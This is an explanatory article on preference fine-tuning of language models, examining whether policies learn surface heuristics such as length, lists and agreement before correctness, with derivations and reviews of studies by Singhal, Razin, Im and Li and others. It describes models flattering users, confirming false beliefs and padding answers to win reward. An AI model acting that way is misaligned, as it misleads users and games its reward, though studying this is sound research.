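# Surface heuristics learned early in preference fine-tuning of language models

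## How preference fine-tuning works and what it means to learn a feature first

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. The judgements come from paid annotators, users' votes or another AI model. Developers use it, along with other methods, to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Models trained this way usually become more helpful, but they also tend to write longer answers with more lists, and observers often find the answers vaguer or more agreeable. One popular explanation holds that models learn these features first, because they are easy to produce and correlate with what judges choose, and become more helpful only later. Much of the evidence people cite for this explanation does not measure the order in which models learn.

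### The training pipeline

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about a governor, a senator, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

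The first step of that further training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but now it trains on example responses to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which made the method well known, used about 13,000 prompts for this step to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. SFT teaches the model to imitate the examples, but has no way to mark one response as worse than another.

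Preference pairs supply that missing information. The SFT model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one or ranks them. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

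Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score does not change this probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

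Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, $\phi$, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The formula contains the verdict and no reason for it. Any property that separates winners from losers lowers the loss, whether the judge cared about that property or not.

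The next step trains the language model itself, which in this role has the name policy. The aim is a high score with limited movement away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally the SFT model), and KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Most early work solved this problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta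 \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each score. It then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy from straying far from the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.

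The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Some arithmetic shows what this means for a feature like length. Take two responses that were equally likely before training, and let the reward model score the longer one a single point higher. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal policy writes the longer one about 7 times as often as the shorter. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000. A modest and steady bonus for length in the reward model can therefore become a near-certainty in the policy. But the formula describes only the end point. Whether length or correctness moves first on the way there depends on the path the optimiser takes, and the solution contains no information about that.

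Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same end point, in theory, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

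$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy still orders wrongly count for more. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO matches reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model, only under an implicit assumption. The two also differ in their training data, since PPO learns from responses that the policy has just written, while standard DPO learns from a fixed collection. An order of learning found under one method may not hold under the other.

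### Surface heuristics and substance

Suppose a user writes that water must boil at a higher temperature on a mountain, and asks whether pasta therefore cooks faster there. One response corrects the user in two sentences, explaining that the lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature, so the pasta needs longer. The other praises the user's reasoning, confirms it, and adds five bullet points on altitude, heat and cooking times that all build on the mistake. An annotator who knows the physics picks the short answer, but one who doesn't, and who has forty more pairs to get through that afternoon, may well pick the long one.

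A surface heuristic is a rule based on an easily detected property of a response that correlates with reward but isn't what judges are supposed to reward. Examples are "longer is better", "bullet points are better" and "agreement is better", each of which selects the wrong answer in the pasta case. Substance means the properties judges are supposed to reward, such as correctness, relevance and usefulness. A study has to measure substance independently of the reward model, for instance by checking answers against known facts, because a higher reward score doesn't by itself show that substance improved. Using an AI judge only partly solves this problem. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared policies using simulated preferences from OpenAI models and warned that this measure may itself favour length.

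The pasta example is easier to interpret than most real data because the heuristics and the substance favour opposite choices. Usually they overlap, so a single choice can't show which property decided it. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem early on, when they trained summarisation models on 60,000 human comparisons. The models became what they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source text and skipped the irrelevant opening. Copying is a good way to be accurate, and the instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers also suspected that some annotators were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The models may therefore have learned something close to substance or the annotators' shortcut, and the summaries would look the same either way.

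Length has the same ambiguity. Singhal and colleagues note that a longer output may be more informative, in which case length is legitimate to optimise. Adding the amount of vinegar and a reminder to rinse improves instructions for descaling a kettle, while restating the question only makes them longer. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes, where the problem is that the answers don't suit such simple questions. So a rise in length is not evidence of a heuristic until someone has checked what the extra words contain or compared answers of equal length.

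Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style, partly to defend it, since the way something is explained affects how well a reader takes it in. He also rejects the view that post-training (everything that follows pretraining) is superficial. A model whose answers have become warmer and better organised may be more useful to readers, even if training has added no new knowledge.

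### Attribution, learnability and timing

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether surface features come first, and writers often run them together.

After training, attribution measures the share of a reward gain that a feature explains. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses from before and after PPO into 20-token length bins and compared the average reward within each bin. Because responses in the same bin have similar lengths, the rise within bins estimates the part of the gain that length does not explain. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long-form answers, that part was 2% of the total gain under standard PPO.

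This figure doesn't show the order in which the model learned the features. In a run of 1,000 updates, for example, accuracy might improve over the first 200 and length might grow over the remaining 800. If the added length raised the reward more than the added accuracy did, a comparison of the model before and after training would attribute most of the gain to length, even though accuracy improved first.

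Learnability concerns which preferences a reward model fits with confidence. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for several epochs (complete passes through the data) and recorded the gap between the winner's score and the loser's for every pair. The pairs with large positive gaps were mostly ones in which the longer response had won. When the model was confidently wrong, it had usually given the higher score to a longer response that had lost. This is good evidence that length is easy for a reward model to use, but weak evidence about the order in which features are learned, for two reasons. They averaged the gaps over epochs and left out the first epoch as too noisy, though that is where one would look for a feature learned early. The gaps also come from the reward model, which in the standard pipeline finishes training before PPO begins, so the policy is trained against all of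 the reward model's tendencies from the first update.

Timing evidence comes from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A researcher measures the surface feature and the substance at each checkpoint to see which changes first. Only this design shows the order directly, because the others don't include time as a variable.

Response length is measured in tokens and accuracy in percentage points, so deciding which changed first requires a convention, such as comparing the checkpoints at which each has completed half of its eventual change. Early changes in length are also easier to detect. A computer can count tokens exactly, whereas an accuracy score near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a real early gain of two points would be hard to distinguish from noise. The comparison also depends on whether training progress is measured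 by update number or KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so two policies at the same update number may have moved different distances from the reference model.

Different kinds of evidence can disagree widely, as a study of one phrase shows. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) investigated why "rather than" has become so common in papers on natural language processing. With length held constant, responses containing the phrase had higher odds of winning in three of four preference datasets, by 37% and 24% in the two judged by human raters and by 9% in the Tülu 3 data. Four open reward models also scored sentences higher with a "rather than" clause than with another clause of equal length. Based on these results,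 one would expect preference fine-tuning to make the phrase more frequent.

The researchers then had the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 write papers from real titles and abstracts, using its checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. For abstracts from 2026, the phrase appeared in first drafts 0.44 times per thousand words after SFT, 0.22 times after DPO and 0.21 times after reinforcement learning. For abstracts from 2019, it was rare at every stage. The test is small, with one draft per paper and fewer than thirty uses of the phrase at each stage, so it can't rule out a modest effect. It does show that the policy need not learn a preference that is present in the data and in reward models.

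### Order within a run and order across stages

The Tülu 3 comparison is between whole training stages, not points within one run. Within a single DPO or PPO run, the loss and the data source normally stay the same, so if length changes before accuracy, the cause is probably how the optimiser, policy and reward interact. Between SFT and preference fine-tuning, the data, loss and learning rate may all change at once. A feature that appears only at the later stage may be hard to learn, or it may have been absent from the earlier data. Developers chose the order of the stages, so that order is not evidence of which features a model learns most readily.

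Training before preference fine-tuning can also hide a change. If the SFT examples are full of bullet points, the policy may start preference fine-tuning with a high bullet count. A flat count after that would mean the policy had learned the habit before measurement began. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the winning responses and using the result as the reference model. If the winners are longer on average, the model could learn to write longer responses before the first DPO update.

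Current pipelines make "early" even harder to define, because a model can learn a feature early in one round but late in training overall. Ouyang and colleagues already noted that developers can repeat the reward-model and PPO steps with fresh comparisons. Tülu 3, in Lambert's account, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, and leading models by 2026 go through many rounds.

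The order in which a model learns features matters beyond the quality of chatbots because some researchers use it as evidence about how models acquire objectives. A heuristics-first account holds that a trained model acquires narrow, context-bound rules before it has any broad objective, and that its objectives grow out of those rules. If so, a rule such as "agree when the user states an opinion" should be measurable in the model's behaviour before any general aim of being helpful or of pleasing the user.

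## Why an easily produced feature can move before a valuable one

A policy's answers can get longer before they get more accurate even when no neural network is involved. The exact solution of the penalised objective produces this order whenever the starting policy's answers vary a lot in length and are rarely correct. The order alone therefore doesn't show that neural networks prefer simple rules.

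### How fast a feature shifts

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $s = 1/\beta$, so a weaker KL penalty means a larger $s$. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}$.

Now take any measurable feature $g$ of a response, such as its number of tokens, or a mark of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a given prompt, its average under the ideal policy is

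$$\mathbb{E}_s[g] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,g(x,y)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}$$

Differentiating with respect to $s$ puts an extra factor of $r$ inside each sum, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_s[g] = \mathbb{E}_s[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_s[g]\,\mathbb{E}_s[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_s(g, r)$$

A feature's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward across the current policy's responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and apply it to agreement with users' false beliefs.

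The covariance between a feature and the reward is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. A feature that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so it can't move, however highly the reward model scores it. If a fraction $p$ of responses have some yes-or-no property, its variance is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the property is very rare or nearly universal.

The quantity $s$ measures optimisation pressure, not training steps. Each value of $s$ describes the end point of a separate run, trained to completion with its own $\beta$. Shapira and colleagues treat PPO as an approximation to the ideal policy only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model. The derivative therefore predicts how weakly optimised policies differ from strongly optimised ones. Applying it to early and late checkpoints of one run requires another assumption.

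### A worked example

Suppose the reward is

$$r = 0.5\,L + 2\,C$$

where $L$ is the length of an answer in standard deviations from the starting average, and $C$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct answer earns as much as four standard deviations of extra length, so this reward model values correctness highly. At the start, length follows a normal distribution, 2% of answers are correct, and the two are independent.

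The initial rate is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ for length and $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98$, or about 0.04, for correctness. These rates are in different units, so a fairer comparison is how much each feature adds to the reward. Per unit of $s$, length adds $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ points at first and correctness adds about $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$.

Because the features are independent, each follows its own path. Average length is $0.5s$, and the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{2s}$:

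| $s$ | Average length (standard deviations above start) | Correct answers | Reward gained through length | Reward gained through correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 13% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 29% | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 53% | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 89% | 0.75 | 1.74 |

Length contributes more of the reward gain than correctness does until $s$ reaches about 1.1. Half the answers are correct when $s$ is about 1.95. An attribution study of the policy would find that length accounts for about two thirds of the gain at $s = 0.5$ and 30% at $s = 3$, although the reward function is the same at both points.

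Length moves before correctness in the example because the starting policy's answers already vary more in length than in correctness. If 10% of answers had been correct at the start, correctness would have contributed more of the gain from the beginning, under the same reward. Nothing in the example makes length simpler than correctness or easier for a model to represent.

Which feature changes first in this example also depends on where the comparison stops. If it stops at $s = 3$, length completes half of its total change at $s = 1.5$ and correctness at about $s = 1.9$, so length comes first. If it stops at $s = 6$, the halfway points are $s = 3$ for length and about $s = 2$ for correctness, so correctness comes first. The order reverses because correctness can't go above 100%, while length in this example can grow without limit.

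The KL penalty shows the same effect. For small $s$, the ideal policy's KL divergence from the start is about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2$ times the variance of the reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives this approximation for tilted distributions of this kind. Moving the average of a single feature $g$ by a small amount $\delta$ therefore requires a divergence of at least about $\delta^2/(2\,\mathrm{Var}(g))$, so a feature with little starting variance needs more divergence to move the same distance. In the example, a divergence of 0.02 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) allows a reward gain of 0.10 points if the policy changes only length, and 0.07 if it changes only correctness. At 1.27 nats, the gain is 0.80 points through length or 0.96 through correctness. Correctness therefore gives the larger gain only when the penalty is loose enough to allow a large divergence.

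### Correlated features and slow rewards

Real features are rarely independent. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $f_i$ with weights $w_i$, the rate for feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_j, r) = w_j\,\mathrm{Var}(f_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)$$

The sum on the right can move a feature that has no weight in the reward model. If correct answers tend to be longer because they include the working, training with a reward model that doesn't reward length directly still makes answers longer as correctness rises.

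Something similar happens in DPO. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) divide features into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. In their analysis, DPO can come to rely on a spurious feature because winners have more of it on average than losers, or because differences in it correlate with differences in core features. Both are properties of the distribution of pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help. They propose adding ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, with the labeled winner chosen at random. The analysis assumes a log-linear policy and covers the solution DPO reaches, but not the order in which it learns features.

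*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best result linking reward variance to actual training time. It studies policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. It proves that, with exact gradients and a very small learning rate, the time the expected reward takes to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting variance of the reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound covers the true reward as well as the reward model's score.

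A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one, if the accurate model gives nearly the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues also showed that the same reward model can produce high reward variance with one starting policy and low variance with another, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory. The theorem concerns the total variance of the reward, so it doesn't predict the order in which features change within a run. But it makes the worked example a more plausible account of training, because a reward for something the policy almost never does provides little training signal.

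### Extractability

The policy described so far is a list of responses with probabilities. A real policy is a network with the same parameters for every prompt, and it can use some distinctions more easily than others. Extractability is how easily a feature can be read from a pretrained model's internal representations.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled test of the effect of a feature's extractability. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews. The version they used had already been adapted to film reviews. A target feature in the prompt determined whether a positive or a negative continuation earned reward. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the policy earned reward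 for positive text after a high rating and negative text after a low one. Some prompts also had the word "review" after the rating, a spurious feature that usually appeared only when the rating was high. The policy could therefore do well by using either the rating or the word.

The researchers measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL). They trained a classifier to detect the feature and counted the bits needed to transmit the correct labels with its help. If the classifier becomes accurate after a few examples, the labels take few bits and the feature is easy to extract. In the rating task, the word had an MDL of 117 and the rating had an MDL of 207, a ratio of 0.57. A ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to extract than the target.

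They then varied the share of counter-examples, which were training prompts with the spurious feature but not the target. With no counter-examples, nothing in the training data distinguished the two features, and policies relied more on the target in tasks where it was relatively easier to extract. In three tasks where the spurious feature was easier, the share of counter-examples needed for high reward on spurious-only test prompts rose as the target became harder to extract:

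| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL ratio (spurious/target) | Counter-examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" instead of "movie" | The article "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Even number of spaces in the opening | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 in the last row doesn't show that GPT-2 learned to count spaces. Spurious-only prompts call for negative text, so a policy that always writes negative text gets the maximum score on them. In the space-counting task, Cruz and colleagues found that reward fell sharply on prompts with both features when counter-examples were common. One explanation they suggest is that the policy had learned to write negative text every time. They also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and tested only one pair of features at a time.

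More importantly for learning order, the experiment measures which feature the final policy relies on, not when it began to rely on it. A policy that uses the rating at the end of training might have used the word "review" for the first fifty updates, or might never have used it. The experiment's features are also in the prompt, whereas a policy has to produce length and bullet points in its response. The result applies more directly to reward models, which take responses as input and whose scores often correlate with length, and to agreement with the user, whose opinion is in the prompt.

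Cruz and colleagues adapted their design from a study of supervised learning. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned several language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, on 20 datasets with different pairs of target and spurious features. Sentence length was one of the spurious features. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counter-examples a model needed to classify almost perfectly, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

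There is evidence on timing for image classifiers. In a standard test with coloured digits, where colour usually predicts the label, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the network learns the colour rapidly at first and that the digit becomes dominant only later. The popular explanation of preference fine-tuning predicts the same pattern, though this test involves a different kind of training. The two features must differ enough in difficulty for this to happen. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) measures difficulty by prediction depth, roughly how many layers a network needs before its prediction settles, and argues that the model begins to treat the two features equivalently as their depths approach each other.

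The amount of data may also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the description-length principle to predict which features a learner will use. Under that principle, a complicated rule takes more bits to state than a simple one, so a learner should favor it only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more bits than the rule adds. In a run that passes through its data once, the number of examples seen grows with time, which suggests that simple rules should come first. This extension from data to time is an inference, and it may not hold for preference fine-tuning, which starts from a network that has already learned many features.

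### Distinguishable preferences

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) provides direct evidence on the speed of preference learning. Im and Li used an Anthropic dataset in which each persona, such as "agreeableness" or "subscribes to Buddhism", has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and used DPO to train it to prefer "Yes" for the statements that fit and "No" for the rest.

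Each statement produces a vector in the model's last hidden layer. Preference distinguishability is the distance between the average vector for the fitting statements, $\mu_+$, and the average for the others, $\mu_-$. Im and Li proved that after $t$ steps of DPO, with high probability,

$$\|W_U(t) - W_U(0)\| \;\le\; 6\,\beta\,\eta\,t\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding layer, which turns the last hidden vector into scores for the next token, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Doubling the distance between the averages doubles the limit on how far the weights can have moved.

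This is an upper bound, so it allows faster learning but doesn't guarantee it. A further theorem guarantees it when the vectors vary little around their averages. The model's decision boundary then turns towards the best direction at a rate that also grows with distinguishability. Both results assume that DPO updates only the unembedding layer, that the choice is between two single-token answers, and that the vectors have limited spread and no very heavy tails. The proof also requires a small enough learning rate and a $\beta$ that shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider.

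When a model learns several preferences together, they affect one another. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two averages for preference $i$. The first DPO update is proportional to the mean of all these differences, $\bar b$, and the average improvement on preference $i$ is proportional to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. Suppose two preferences have differences of length 3 and 1 at right angles to each other. The products are then 4.5 and 0.5, so the first update improves the more distinguishable preference nine times as much. If the differences point the same way, the ratio falls to three, because the update for each preference also improves the other.

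Im and Li tested the prediction by updating all the parameters of Llama-2-7B. The loss again fell faster for more distinguishable preferences. When they trained the model on two preferences at once, the one with higher priority improved faster, and preferences with similar priorities improved at similar rates. They found the same effect of distinguishability in Mistral-7B. They caution that the theory may not apply to methods other than DPO, though they expect distinguishability to have a similar effect in reinforcement learning.

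These loss curves are evidence about timing in preference fine-tuning, but they don't compare a surface heuristic with substance. Of the five personas in the main test, "subscribes to Buddhism" was the most distinguishable and "subscribes to average utilitarianism" the least. Buddhism isn't a shallower subject than utilitarianism, but its statements may be easier to tell apart, perhaps because they contain more distinctive words. Applying the result to length or agreement would require measuring, before training begins, how well a model's representations separate long responses from short ones, and correct ones from incorrect ones.

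### Which causes lie in the network

A surface feature can therefore shift early for several reasons, only some of which concern how networks learn. One test is to imagine replacing the network with a lookup table that stores a separate probability for every response to every prompt. If the feature would still shift first, its early shift is not evidence of a bias in the network.

Starting variance passes this test, since the worked example is a lookup table. Razin and colleagues also proved their comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models for lookup tables. The features on which a policy varies at the start depend on its pretraining and SFT, but they reflect what the model already does, not a preference for simple rules during preference fine-tuning. An experimenter can reduce the influence of starting variance by choosing questions that the model already answers correctly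 about half the time, because correctness varies most on those questions.

The strength of a feature's correlation with reward would also affect what a lookup table learns. This correlation comes from the judges and the choice of response pairs, and adding ties is one way to weaken it. However, the reward model is itself a network and may give length more weight than the judges did. A policy with no bias of its own would then still learn the reward model's bias.

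The KL penalty also remains after the replacement, because it depends on the starting policy and the $\beta$ that developers choose. In the idealised calculation it is hardly a separate cause, since the features that incur a large penalty when moved are the ones that vary little under the starting policy. Repeating a run with several values of $\beta$ would show how much the order in which features move depends on the penalty.

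Extractability depends on a model's internal representations. A lookup table has none, so every feature is equally easy for it to learn. If length still moves first when length and correctness have similar starting variance, correlation with reward and KL penalty, extractability is the most likely explanation, and the result would be evidence of a bias in the network. The same applies to distinguishability, which Im and Li measure inside the model. The bias may come from pretraining rather than the architecture, since pretraining shapes which features are easy to extract. The "low-hanging fruit prior", the idea that training first finds whatever is easiest to learn, needs evidence of such a bias.

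## Response length in reward models and in policy training

Length is a good feature for testing the claim that models learn surface heuristics first, because it is easy to measure and the longer answer wins more often in most preference datasets. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a reward gain comes from length and how strongly reward models depend on it. There is less evidence about when length changes during training, and most of it comes from later work.

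### How much of the reward gain length explains

Singhal and colleagues started from Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and used three datasets whose preference labels come from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long-form answers, judged by human annotators. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes is preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under different instructions, such as one asking for unhelpful output, and the instructions determine which reply is preferred.

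For each dataset they trained a reward model and ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps. They then computed the non-length reward gain, which compares answers of similar length from before and after PPO:

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $b$ is a bin 20 tokens wide, $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in that bin, and the weight $w_b$ is proportional to the number of answers in the bin. Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers are short, with a reward of 0, and 20 are long, with a reward of 1. After training, 20 are short and 80 are long, and each group scores 0.1 higher than before. The average reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but the non-length gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total gain.

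| Dataset | Average tokens, SFT model | Average tokens after PPO | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The gains are rounded, so the shares don't match them exactly. According to the paper's text, length explains 70–90% of the gains for WebGPT and RLCD, but its table implies 98% for WebGPT and 73% for RLCD.

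The high non-length share on Stack doesn't necessarily mean its reward model was better. The SFT model's answers there were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had little room to raise the reward by lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

The 2% for WebGPT is also uncertain, because PPO lengthened those answers so much that few bins contained answers from both models. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, under which WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Length still explains most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, though perhaps slightly less on WebGPT than the 2% implies.

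If a run with a strong penalty resembles an earlier stage of a run with a weak one, comparing these two settings gives a rough check on whether length was learned first. If it was, the non-length share should be smaller under the strong penalty. That share was smaller on RLCD (19% against 27%), larger on WebGPT (15% against 2%), and little different on Stack. These results give no consistent sign that length came first, though the comparison is weak because it uses the end points of separate runs.

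### A reward based only on length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that contains no information about the content of the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has $L$ tokens. This target was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and PPO was run as before. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates against the SFT model and average lengths in tokens.

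| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Differences of one or two points are within sampling error for 500 comparisons. The length-only reward therefore did about as well as the learned reward models on all three datasets.

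The researchers acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but such a bias can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than length-only PPO but a much lower win rate. On Stack, the longest of eight won 57% of comparisons, so such a bias could account for most of the gain there.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that length-only PPO improved answers because of the KL penalty. Repetitive text is unlikely under the SFT model, so a policy that pads its answers with repetition incurs a large penalty. The penalty is smaller if the policy adds length by writing the sort of detailed answer that the SFT model already wrote some of the time. Without the penalty, length-only PPO wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won less often. If this explanation is right, rewarding length also increased detail because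 the SFT model's longer answers tended to be more detailed.

This makes win rates hard to use as evidence of learning order. The length-only policies won more comparisons even though their reward contained no information about quality, so a rising win rate doesn't show that a policy has learned anything about substance from a reward model.

### Length in the reward model

Singhal and colleagues measured how closely reward follows length by generating eight answers to each prompt and computing the correlation between length and reward within each set. Comparing answers to the same prompt keeps differences between prompts from affecting the result. They also measured the reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher.

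| Reward model | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Trained with added mismatched pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

A rule that always picks the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model is only about six points more accurate than this rule. The WebGPT data favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlate closely with length.

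One way to remove the preference for length from the data is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length, but accuracy fell almost to chance. Either the remaining labels contained little else the model could learn, or too few pairs remained to learn it from.

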